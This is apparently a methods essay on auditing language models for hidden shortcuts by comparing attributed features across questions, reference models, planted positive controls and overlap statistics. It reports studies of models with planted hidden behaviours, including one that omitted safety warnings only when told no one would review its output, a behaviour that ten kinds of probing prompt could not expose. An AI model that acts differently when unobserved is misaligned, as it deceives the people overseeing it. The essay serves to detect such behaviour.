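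The highest overlap a tester could expect also varies between models. For grammar ratings, two halves of the same data shared 76% of their top 100 edges on Qwen2.5-7B but only 35% on Gemma-3-12B, well below the 65–80% that Feldhus and colleagues quote as the usual ceiling. An overlap of 30% between two tasks would be close to the maximum in Gemma-3-12B but less than half the maximum in Qwen2.5-7B. A reference model is useful only if its ceiling is similar, which is a good reason to choose one of the same family and size.

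### Which model to use as the reference

The easiest model to compare against is the one the suspect model was fine-tuned from. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares each of seven models with planted behaviours to the unmodified Qwen3-14B. The starting model has the same architecture and much of the same knowledge. But fine-tuning changes many things besides the shortcut, such as how the model formats its answers, and any of them could change the overlap. Both models will also have any shortcut that came from the original training.

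An earlier checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, is closer to the suspect model. It helps only if the model learned the shortcut after that point. If the model instead learned an easy rule early and more careful methods later, the earlier copy would rely on the shortcut more. The earlier copy may also answer fewer of the questions correctly, leaving a smaller and easier set to compare.

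The best reference is a model trained the same way, but on data where the shortcut fails. For the sentence-pattern models of Shaib and colleagues, the reference would learn the same facts from the same patterns, shuffled so that no pattern indicated the kind of fact. Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models this way. In one pair, a version of Qwen3-8B left out safety warnings only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the response, while its control always gave them. Ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the hidden behaviours couldn't distinguish the models from their controls.

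The researchers told the two models apart by training both on open examples of the behaviour while allowing only 5% of the parameters to change. The model that already had the behaviour took it up more strongly. This shows that comparing a matched pair can reveal a difference that ordinary prompting misses, although the test does not measure feature overlap.

Training a sibling requires access to the training process and a good idea of what the shortcut is, which an outside tester may not have. One sibling may also be too few. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT on the same examples, and the copies still varied enormously in how much they relied on word matching. It is better to train several siblings and check each on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

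A tester without access to training can compare the suspect model with one from another family, though such models differ in many other ways. Kane and colleagues compared Gemma with Qwen and OLMo, and also compared behaviours within one model. Gemma was already known to express distress, and it needed fewer parameters to learn to do this than to learn to answer in Greek. A tester could similarly compare the suspect model's overlap on questions that the shortcut can answer with its overlap on similar questions that the shortcut can't answer.

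### Building a model with a planted shortcut

A reference model shows what the test finds when there is no shortcut. A *positive control*, a model known to have one, shows whether the test would detect it.

To build a model that uses a shortcut, a researcher could take questions on many subjects and put a short list of words before each, with the right answer always third. Training on these would reward the model for copying the third word whatever the question was about. A sibling model would train on the same questions and lists, but with the right answer in a random position. To check whether the first model had learned the shortcut, the researcher would then put a wrong answer third. A model with the shortcut should repeat that answer, and the sibling should not. For the overlap test, the researcher would put the right answer third again so that both models can answer correctly.

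This behavioural check doesn't establish that the model uses the same internal route for every subject. Makou and colleagues show how to check the model's internals too. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules. Before tracing any circuits, they switched off the attention heads in three of the four layers, and then the MLP blocks in the same layers. In one model, removing the heads reduced copying accuracy from 100% to zero but left memorised answers intact. Removing the MLP blocks cut accuracy on memorised answers to 20% and hardly affected copying.

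Six models passed this check, and the researchers excluded the seventh because its memorised answers also depended on attention. They also decided in advance what would count as success. Circuits traced repeatedly for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, compared with the 14% expected from their size alone.

That experiment used two mechanisms, whereas a control for the overlap test needs one shortcut that serves many subjects. The same order of work would suit both, with the researcher confirming the mechanism by another method before checking whether the overlap test detects it.

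### When planted behaviours are too easy to find

A test that detects a planted shortcut may do worse on a natural one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, so a test's success rate depends partly on the training method.

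One reason is that narrow training can change a model's activity even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 modified models, including some that had learned false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its unmodified original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activity over the first few tokens. That difference alone often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

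If training shifts a model's activity in the same direction on all text, the same features may appear behind every answer even when no shortcut determines any of them. The modified model would then show more overlap than its original, and the overlap test could give a false positive. A sibling model with the same kind of training should have a similar shift, so it is a fairer reference than the original. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces that training left, but in some cases the model also learned the planted behaviour less well.

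Many modified models also behave oddly in general. In 2026, researchers tested a range of public ones and found that most had less consistent preferences and followed instructions less well than their originals, even when they kept their MMLU scores. Some of the Qwen3-14B models in AuditBench, whose main results came from Llama models, leaked their training data. They mentioned fictional names from it in 15.2% of 18,584 responses, and in a sample of 300 such responses, 41% had no connection with the prompt. A test that flags a model like this may have detected the damage instead of the planted behaviour.

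### A checklist for someone else's question set

- Can you guess a question's format or answer from its subject? If so, the set doesn't separate them.
- Did both models answer every question correctly in the format used?
- Could a shortcut have produced those right answers?
- Do rewordings of one question overlap much more than unrelated questions do?
- Did the testers attribute each question separately, or average over a mixture?
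- Does the reference model have the same size, family and style of training, and did anyone check that it lacks the shortcut?
- Did the same questions expose a planted shortcut when the testers compared that model with a matched sibling?

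## Attributing each answer to internal features

After choosing the questions and models, a tester needs a list of the units that mattered for each answer. The usual methods compare the model's answer with what it would have been if a unit had behaved differently. Some run the model with the unit changed, while others estimate the result, which takes much less compute but is less accurate.

### Activation patching

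Activation patching makes the comparison directly. It needs two prompts, such as the question about the state containing Dallas and a contrasting question about the state containing Oakland. It also needs a number, *m*, that measures the answer. One option is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", where a *logit* is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The researcher runs the model on the Dallas question but overwrites one unit's activity, *a*, with the value it had on the Oakland question, *a′*:

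effect = *m*(Dallas question, with *a* replaced by *a′*) − *m*(Dallas question)

If *m* falls sharply, the unit was helping to produce "Austin". Researchers use this result as the standard for checking faster methods, but testing each unit takes a separate run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat a neuron at each token position as a separate unit, so they count 2.7 billion neuron units to test for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. An overlap test would multiply that count by the number of questions and the number of models.

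### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. It uses the *gradient*, which is the rate at which *m* changes when a unit's activity changes slightly:

estimated effect = (*a′* − *a*) × gradient of *m* at *a*

The model runs forward once on each prompt to record the activity, then one backward pass gives the gradients for every unit.

Suppose a unit's activity is 2.0 on the Dallas question and 0.5 on the Oakland question, and the gradient is 0.8. The estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.8 = −1.2, so replacing 2.0 with 0.5 should reduce the lead of "Austin" by 1.2. This assumes that *m* changes at a constant rate between 2.0 and 0.5. If the unit contributes 0.2*a*² to *m*, the gradient at 2.0 is still 0.8, but the contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.05, so the true effect is −0.75 and the estimate is 60% too large.

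Errors of this size are common in real models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the two methods on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The error was worst on factual recall, an obvious choice for an overlap test, where it was 42% or more in all five models tested.

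A tester only needs to know which units belong on the list, so the ranking matters more than the size of each score. On Gemma-2-2B's factual task, the error was 52%, but the rankings from activation patching and attribution patching still agreed fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.72). The risk of listing the wrong units is greatest near the cut-off. One attention head in GPT-2, known for detecting repeated words, ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a top-20 list based on attribution patching would have left it out.

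Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change. They correct for it by adding half the curvature (the rate at which the gradient changes) times the square of the change in activity. In the example above, the curvature is 0.4, so the correction is ½ × 0.4 × 1.5² = 0.45, which gives the true effect of −0.75. The correction is less exact in real networks. It moved the GPT-2 head up to 12th place. In Llama-3.1-8B, applying it in five small steps reduced the error from 20% to 4% on a task about who receives an object, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall.

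Attribution patching can also miss important units. Kramár and colleagues describe two causes. First, an attention head may already be so focused on one word that a small change makes no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change would matter. Second, a unit's direct effect on the answer may nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either one hides the net effect. They recommend ranking units with attribution patching and confirming the top ones with activation patching. This removes units that scored too high, but a shortcut that scored too low on every question would still be missing from every list of top units.

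### Averaging the gradient with EAP-IG

*Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts instead of only one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced it to score edges:

edge score = (*a′* − *a*) × average gradient of *m* at the receiving unit

Here *a* and *a′* are the outputs of the sending unit on the two prompts. To get the average, the researchers blend the numbers that represent the two prompts in different proportions and run the model on each blend. They found that five blends were enough, so the method takes up to five times as long as attribution patching. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges directly would take one run per edge.

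In the earlier example, suppose the five blends gave activities of 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0. The average gradient would be 0.56 and the estimated effect would be −0.84, much closer to the true −0.75.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025) uses a similar method for features, with ten steps between a feature's two activity levels. Marks, Rager and colleagues found it more accurate than attribution patching in the earliest layers, but it must process layers one at a time, so the computation required also grows with the depth of the model.

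The units that EAP-IG selects depend heavily on the data and settings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw a new sample of the same kind of prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing how the scores were combined and how activity was replaced produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with a typical circuit for the same task was only 0.086. If researchers used different settings for the chemistry and history questions, the overlap could be low for that reason alone.

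### Relevance patching

*Relevance patching* (RelP) keeps the difference in activity but replaces the gradient with a steadier number, called a propagation coefficient:

score = (*a′* − *a*) × propagation coefficient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calculates the coefficient by working backwards from the answer using fixed rules. The rules treat several nonlinear steps as if they multiplied their input by a fixed amount. For example, an attention head weights each earlier word by its relevance, and RelP holds those weights at their values on the prompt. When two quantities are multiplied together, each gets half the credit, which prevents credit from appearing or disappearing on the way back through the layers.

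RelP takes about as much computation as attribution patching. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, its scores correlated with those from activation patching at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention heads. Researchers also have to choose suitable rules for each model design. RelP and EAP-IG can select different units for the same answer, so a tester should use one method throughout.

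### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence each other as well as the answer. Ameisen and colleagues build one by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones. For a given prompt, they keep the attention weights fixed and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and the added errors. Each contribution is an edge:

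edge from *s* to *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The weight is the sum of the contributions from all direct routes from *s* to *t*, through attention heads and the residual stream. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

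The most demanding step is training the transcoder, which for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features. Interpreting the graphs is also slow. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B contains 600 to 5,000 features and takes an experienced person about two hours to interpret. An overlap test can skip most of this interpretation because it requires only each feature's total influence on the answer, both direct and through other features.

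### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, so it shows what information moved between words but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. They suspect that it mainly affected which words the attention heads attended to.

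This is a serious gap for an overlap test, because many shortcuts could consist mostly of attending to the right position. In the planted shortcut described earlier, a model copies the third word in a list. The graph would show features for whichever word was third, and these would differ for every question. It would omit the mechanism that selected the third word, so the overlap could be low even though every answer came from the same shortcut. RelP also fixes the attention weights, so it has the same problem when the units are neurons or features. One solution is to score attention heads as well, because the head that copies the word should then appear in every question's list of units.

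The other gap is the *error terms*, the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not reproduce. Adding them back makes the graph's answer match the model's exactly, but there is no way to trace where they came from.

Leaving error terms out of the overlap may hide a shortcut, but counting each layer's error as a unit would inflate the overlap by putting the same few units in nearly every list. Error terms are best left out, but how much of each answer they account for should still be reported, because Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted a model's performance.

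### Features that switch on and off near the cut-off

Attribution graphs also assume that switching off one feature doesn't change which other features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this assumption on sparse autoencoders that use a *TopK* rule, which scores every feature but keeps only the highest few active. In one set of these autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M, only 16 of 32,768 features stay active at each token position.

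Suppose, for example, that an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three candidates score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. The third is inactive, so its activity counts as zero. Switching off a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8 and raises the third to 2.95. The third feature now replaces the second, so the third's activity rises from 0 to 2.95 and the second's drops from 3.0 to 0. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection and predicts only that the second feature will fall to 2.8.

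Li tested five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. Switching off one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change, measured by squared size. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

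The distance between a feature's score and the point where it would enter or leave is its *margin*. Li's correction, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted changes to all of the scores and then selects again:

new activity = TopK(old scores + predicted changes)

On the main Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the typical error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The ordinary graph's error was only 0.075 for an autoencoder that keeps every feature with a positive score, so most of the error comes from the hard cut-off. The margin graph does worse than the ordinary graph when many features are switched off together. With all 16 active features removed, its error was 0.670, compared with 0.631.

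Predicting the features better did not improve predictions of the model's output. Li put each graph's predictions back into the model and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb form, as in "the parents are". The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary graph, while predicting no change would have given 0.237.

This happened because Li's test left out changes in the autoencoder's error, the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder fails to capture. When one feature replaces another, this error also changes and cancels much of the apparent jump. The model's real activity therefore changes much less than the list of active features does.

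Two wordings of a question could produce different lists of features even though the model handles them in nearly the same way, which would make the measured overlap too low. To reduce this problem, a tester can attribute several wordings and keep only the features that appear for most of them. The margin graph is of limited use here because, on a graphics processor, it took 3.5 times as long as rerunning the relevant part of the model, which gives the exact answer.

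### Choices that change the result

The lists also depend on which output the tester chooses to explain. In one experiment in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the sum of the five highest logits. This gives credit to units that support any plausible answer, including those that only make the model name some capital city. Explaining the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one in the same format removes units that support both equally. On a multiple-choice question, features for "answer with a letter" would mostly cancel out, while a shortcut that favours the correct letter would remain. The difference is therefore a better choice for most overlap tests.

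The contrasting prompt can hide a shortcut. In the example of the copied list word, an obvious contrast would be the same question with a different third word, but the units that find the third word would be equally active on both prompts. Their *a′* − *a* would be zero, so their score would be zero however important they are. The contrasting prompt has to remove the shortcut, for example by replacing the list with filler, and a tester can only do that if they already suspect what the shortcut is.

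If the tester doesn't suspect a particular shortcut, they can compare each unit with zero activity. A unit's score is then its activity times the gradient or propagation coefficient. Arora and colleagues found that RelP still selected good sets of neurons this way. The method will also pick up more of the model's general-purpose machinery, which makes the reference model more important. Setting units to zero can put a model in a state it would never normally reach, so the tester can instead compare each unit with its average activity. That average should come from ordinary text, because a shortcut that was active on all the test questions would be included in an average over those questions and disappear from the scores.

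Unrelated questions don't line up word for word, so Marks and colleagues add up each feature's scores across all token positions. Positive and negative scores can cancel out, so it may be safer to add their absolute values. Scoring only the last position would be simpler, but it would miss much of the computation at earlier positions. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at which first-layer neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributed most to each predicted word, and more than half the time it was at an earlier position than the prediction. Units at the last position are also more likely to handle the format of the answer, so scoring only those could overstate the overlap between questions.

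Finally, the tester has to decide how high a score must be for a unit to count. Arora and colleagues, in their study of state capitals, kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the total they were explaining, which left 257 for the Dallas question. A strict cut-off can miss a shortcut that is spread over many units, while a loose one includes more units that serve general purposes. A result that holds at only one cut-off is weak evidence.

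The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand. In an overlap test, removing units that appear repeatedly could remove the shortcut itself. The tester should choose any exclusions before seeing the overlap and apply the same ones to both models.

### The case for using neurons

Features have been popular partly because earlier studies needed far fewer features than neurons to explain the same behaviour. When Marks and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2B matches verbs to their subjects, about 500 features explained most of the model's performance, whereas around 50,000 neurons were needed to explain half. The comparison slightly favours features, because the 500 included error terms that each cover many dimensions of activity.

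Arora and colleagues argue that the gap came mostly from how researchers measured neurons. Earlier work often used the output of an MLP block, where the contributions of many neurons are already mixed. Measuring each neuron before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Using RelP instead of integrated gradients closed most of the remaining gap.

A circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance that remains when every unit outside the circuit is held at its average activity. *Completeness* is tested by fixing the units inside the circuit instead, which should leave almost no performance if the circuit is good. On the verb task in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, similar to what features achieved.

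The neurons also seemed to have recognisable functions. Of the 257 behind the Dallas answer, the researchers picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", much like the features Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions the researchers tried.

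Neurons have some practical advantages for an overlap test. Using them doesn't require training a *dictionary* (the full set of features that an autoencoder or transcoder learns), and it leaves no error term. A fine-tuned model also has the same neurons as the model it came from, although training may have changed what they do.

Even in a small circuit, a neuron can have several meanings, so measuring overlap by neurons can overstate it. Measuring by features can understate it, because a dictionary may divide one mechanism into several features. If both neurons and features overlap more than in the reference model, the result is less likely to come from the choice of unit.

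### Faults in the dictionary

*Feature splitting* happens when a dictionary represents one general thing with several narrower features. A model might have a single mechanism for picking the odd one out, but the dictionary could have one feature for doing this with chemical names and another for dates. The chemistry and history questions would then appear to use different features.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A dictionary might have a feature for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". Training rewards the dictionary for using as few features as possible, so the "short" feature may learn to represent the first letter as well. The general feature then stays off for "short", even though the word fits its label. A feature for a shortcut could have similar gaps wherever a more specific feature has taken over its role.

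| Problem | Likely effect on overlap |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Too low, because one shortcut appears as several features |
| Absorption | Too low, because the shared feature is missing from some answers |
| One feature with several unrelated meanings | Too high |
| Shortcut missing from the dictionary | Too low |
| Separate dictionaries for the two models | Either, because one may split or merge features more than the other |

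The last problem is that training a dictionary twice on the same model gives different features. Li trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M from six random starting points, or *seeds*. Only 20% of the features in one dictionary closely matched a single feature in another. The rest either corresponded to a combination of several features or had no close match.

By combining features, Li recovered 85% of one dictionary's attribution graph from another's, measured by squared size. The share fell to 47% when Li used only the features active in the second dictionary. Most of the loss came from features just below the cut-off, so two dictionaries can contain much of the same information and still produce quite different lists of features.

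Comparing feature numbers between separately trained dictionaries is meaningless. A tester should use one dictionary for all of a model's questions, calculate the overlap within that model, and then compare the result with the reference model's. The two models may be able to share a dictionary if they are closely related, but it will probably represent one of them less accurately. Repeating the test with dictionaries trained from other random seeds would show how much the result depends on chance.

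### Comparing features with random baselines

Quality scores are a poor guide to whether a dictionary is good enough for this test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six evaluations from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Two of them, which measure what happens when researchers remove the features linked to a concept, could give lower scores the longer a dictionary trained, so an untrained dictionary could score higher than a trained one. When Chanin compared four similar designs, each trained from three seeds, the top-scoring design on several measures was different for every seed.

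Birardi and Paulo cite an earlier finding that autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores whether the underlying model is trained or has random weights. They therefore tested whether changing the features changed the model's answer. When Gemma-2-2B answered questions about state capitals, they turned down the features for one state and turned up those for another. The model gave the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers. The gap was smaller for questions about painters (18.9% compared with 1.1%).

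These results suggest that features can reflect how a model actually answers. But when the researchers chose features only by their influence on the answer, with about the same total influence as the labelled groups, the method worked in only 4.2% of the state pairs. Many of the most influential features are probably general-purpose, and these could fill a list based on influence alone.

Chanin's audit includes control dictionaries with random weights or shuffled features, and an overlap test could use the same kind of control. If a random dictionary gives the same difference between the suspect and reference models, detecting that difference does not depend on the trained features.

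## Measuring overlap against chance and against another model

Attribution produces a list of scored units for each question. To compare the lists, a tester has to measure how much they overlap and work out how much they would overlap without a shortcut. The choice of measure matters because a shortcut can determine most of an answer even if it involves only a few of the listed units.

### Three measures of overlap

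The Jaccard index is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It depends only on which units are on each list. If both lists have *K* units and share *X* of them, the index is *X* ÷ (2*K* − *X*). Two lists of 100 units that share 50 therefore score 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33.

The index has a lower maximum when the two lists differ in length. If one has 50 units and the other 200, the index cannot exceed 0.25, even if the longer list contains all of the shorter one. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, faced this problem when they compared circuits for ten language tasks. They made each circuit just large enough to recover 85% of the model's performance. One contained 0.71% of the model's edges on average and another 3.00%, so the index for that pair could hardly exceed 0.24.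 They also measured recall, the share of one circuit that another contains. Recall can reach 1 even when the circuits differ in size, but large circuits tend to score well because they contain more edges. Keeping the same number of units for every question avoids both problems.

*Reuse@P* measures overlap across all the questions at once instead of in pairs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it to check whether examples of a single task rely on the same units, but it works equally well for unrelated questions. The tester finds the units that appear on at least *P*% of the lists, calculates what share of each list they make up, and averages the shares. If each list has 100 units, and only 20 units appear on at least half of the lists but those 20 are on every list, Reuse@50 is 20%. Unlike an average over pairs, this method also identifies which units recur.

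*Weighted overlap* takes the scores into account. The tester divides each unit's score, ignoring its sign, by the total for that question, so that the shares for each question add up to 1. For each unit, they then take the smaller of its shares in the two questions:

weighted overlap = sum over all units of min(share in question 1, share in question 2)

A unit with 30% of the attribution for one question and 10% for the other adds 0.10 to the overlap. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle argue that an ideal measure would similarly consider how much each task depends on a unit, as well as whether it uses the unit at all.

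### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and the tester keeps the 100 with the highest scores for each question. If the lists were random, each feature on the first would have a 100 in 16,384 chance of being on the second. For lists of *K* units from a pool of *N*, the expected number of shared units is:

*K*² ÷ *N* = 100² ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.61

This gives a Jaccard index of about 0.003. The *hypergeometric distribution* gives the probability of each possible number of shared units. Hanna and colleagues used it to test circuit overlap in the study that introduced EAP-IG. The probability that two lists share exactly *x* units is:

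C(*K*, *x*) × C(*N* − *K*, *K* − *x*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. In this example, about 2% of random pairs would share three or more features and about 0.3% would share four or more, while sharing 20 by chance would be practically impossible.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models, shows that the Jaccard index expected by chance for lists of a fixed length falls as the pool of units grows. If the tester instead keeps a fixed fraction *f* of the units, the expected index is roughly *f* ÷ (2 − *f*), whatever the size of the pool. For the top 10% of units, this is about 0.05.

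Some features would also recur across questions by chance. If the lists of features for 200 questions were random, the average feature would appear on 1.2 of them, and there would be only about a 1% chance that any of the 16,384 features appeared on ten or more. A feature that recurs in even 5% of the questions is therefore worth examining.

Uniformly random lists are too weak a baseline, because some kinds of unit are much more likely to score highly than others. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found that nearly all their overlaps were significantly above this baseline, although the median overlap was only 0.11. They note that significance depends on how one models a random circuit.

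The choice of baseline can matter a lot in Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. Two random lists of 23 drawn from all 234 units would share about two, giving a Jaccard index of 0.05. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the circuits that EAP-IG selected in the Gemma-2 models. Two random lists of 23 drawn only from the 26 MLP blocks would share about 20, giving an index of 0.79. An overlap well above 0.05 could therefore result from the method's tendency to select MLP blocks.

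A *layer-matched permutation test* accounts for overlap that arises because the lists draw on the same layers. For each question, the tester counts how many units of each type came from each layer, then draws a random list with the same counts. They do this for every question, calculate the average overlap, and repeat, say, 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats with an overlap at least as high as the real one. Suppose the 16,384 features are spread evenly over 16 layers, but every list takes 25 features from each of the same four layers. The number of features two lists are expected to share by chance then rises from 0.61 to 2.4.

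Nearly any model would show more overlap than even a matched baseline, because it uses some general-purpose units across unrelated questions. A stricter test could also preserve the number of lists on which each unit appears, but the baseline would then include the shortcut's recurrence, and the test could not detect the shortcut. Overlap above chance therefore rules out only random overlap, and the tester still needs the reference model.

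### A worked example with two models

Suppose two models answer the same 200 unrelated questions. Each model again has 16,384 features, and each list contains 100 of them. In model A, 20 format features appear on every list and together carry 10% of the attribution. The other 80 features on each list differ from question to question.

Model B has the same 20 format features, which also carry 10%, plus five shortcut features that carry 60%. The remaining 75 features carry 30% and differ between questions. For simplicity, each recurring feature has the same share in every question, and no other feature appears in more than one question.

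| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Features shared by each pair | 20 | 25 |
| Jaccard index | 20 ÷ 180 = 0.11 | 25 ÷ 175 = 0.14 |
| Reuse@50 | 20% | 25% |
| Weighted overlap | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 |

The shortcut determines most of every answer in model B, but it hardly changes the Jaccard index. A difference of 0.03 could easily come from the attribution settings. The weighted overlap is seven times as high.

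But weighted overlap is only as accurate as the scores. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle tried score-based measures in pilot experiments and got very similar results for all pairs of circuits. They blame the attribution method, EAP-IG, which ranks edges better than it estimates the size of their effects. If attribution gave the shortcut features in the example half their correct score, they would have 30 parts out of 70, and the weighted overlap would fall from 0.70 to 0.57. That is still far above 0.10, but a difference between 0.10 and 0.15 would be much less convincing.

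A tester can also calculate the Jaccard index for shorter lists, which requires only the ranking. If the five shortcut features in model B carry 12% each and no other feature carries as much, they are the top five for every question, so the index for the top five is 1. In model A, it would probably be close to 0, because the format features average only 0.5% each. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, similarly repeated their neuron comparison at cut-offs from the top 0.05% to the top 5%. If a tester plots the overlap at several list lengths, a shortcut that depends on a few strong units will be clearest in the shortest lists.

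### Subtracting the reference model's overlap

In the example, 25 features recur in model B. Removing the 20 that also recur in model A leaves the five shortcut features, which the tester can then examine. This works only with neurons or a shared dictionary. With separate dictionaries, the tester can compare only the overall figures of 0.70 and 0.10.

Subtracting each feature's share of the attribution in the reference model is safer than removing every feature that both models use, because a shortcut may use a feature that the reference model also uses. Suppose a feature for answering with a letter carries 0.5% of the attribution in model A, the reference, and 20% in model B. Removing the feature would discard the evidence, whereas subtracting the shares leaves a difference of 19.5 percentage points. Comparing rates of recurrence also avoids an arbitrary threshold. With a threshold of *P*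 = 50, a feature on 48% of model A's lists and 52% of model B's would count as recurring only in model B, although the difference is trivial.

Subtracting one model's overlap from the other's also depends on using the same attribution method for both, because two methods can find different circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons.

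Even with the same method, the two models may have different ceilings. The tester can estimate each ceiling from rewordings of a single question and put both models on the same scale:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − chance) ÷ (overlap for rewordings − chance)

With a chance level of 0.003, a Jaccard index of 0.14 gives an adjusted score of 0.28 if rewordings of the same question overlap by 0.50, but 0.70 if they overlap by only 0.20. The adjustment becomes unreliable when the overlap between rewordings is close to chance, but the attribution is then too noisy for the test anyway.

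### Why not to weight down common units

Researchers who want to find where a model stores a particular fact have good reason to ignore units that appear for every question. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, did this with Llama-2-7B, using multiple-choice questions on six school subjects and in six languages. They multiplied each neuron's attribution score by a weight that falls as the neuron appears on more lists:

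weight = log(number of questions ÷ (number of lists with the neuron + 1))

This would ruin the overlap test because model B's most influential features would drop to the bottom of the ranking. With 200 questions, a unit on one list gets a weight of 4.6 and a unit on all 200 gets −0.005. A shortcut feature that carries 12% of an answer in model B would therefore score −0.0006, while an ordinary feature that carries 0.4% of one answer would score 0.018.

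Chen and colleagues also removed any *common neuron*, meaning one that appeared on more than 30% of the lists. Most of these neurons were in the top layer. To see what they did, the researchers looked at which words each one made more likely. The neurons they give as examples promoted common words such as "in" and "and", the names of months, punctuation marks, and the option letters "B" and "C". The option letters are unsurprising, since the prompts asked the model to reply with only a letter.

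Removing common neurons worked well for finding question-specific ones. The researchers doubled the activity of the selected neurons, then divided the effect on the right answer to the question those neurons were selected for by the effect on unrelated questions. On the language questions, removing common neurons raised this ratio from 10.4 to 41.2.

But the common neurons also had a strong effect on the answers. On the school subjects, doubling the selected neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 919% with the common ones included and 77% without them. On unrelated questions, the figures were 328% and 18%. The model wasn't necessarily using a shortcut, because neurons that help to write a letter would affect every multiple-choice answer. But the discarded neurons are the ones a tester would most want to investigate. One that promotes "B" might only write out an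 answer the model has already worked out, or it might make the model favour "B" whatever the question.

### A shortcut used on a third of the questions

In the example, model B used the shortcut on every question. Suppose it instead uses the shortcut on only 100 of 300 questions and answers the rest as model A does. It then uses the shortcut on both questions in 4,950 of the 44,850 pairs, or 11%. These pairs have a weighted overlap of 0.70 and the others have 0.10, so the average is 0.17. The average Jaccard index is 0.115, compared with 0.111 for model A. Reuse@50 is the same as model A's, because the shortcut features appear on only a third of the lists.

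A shortcut used on a fraction *q* of the questions affects only about *q*² of the pairs. If the model used a shortcut for one answer in ten, the average weighted overlap would be 0.106, which is too low for anyone to notice the shortcut.

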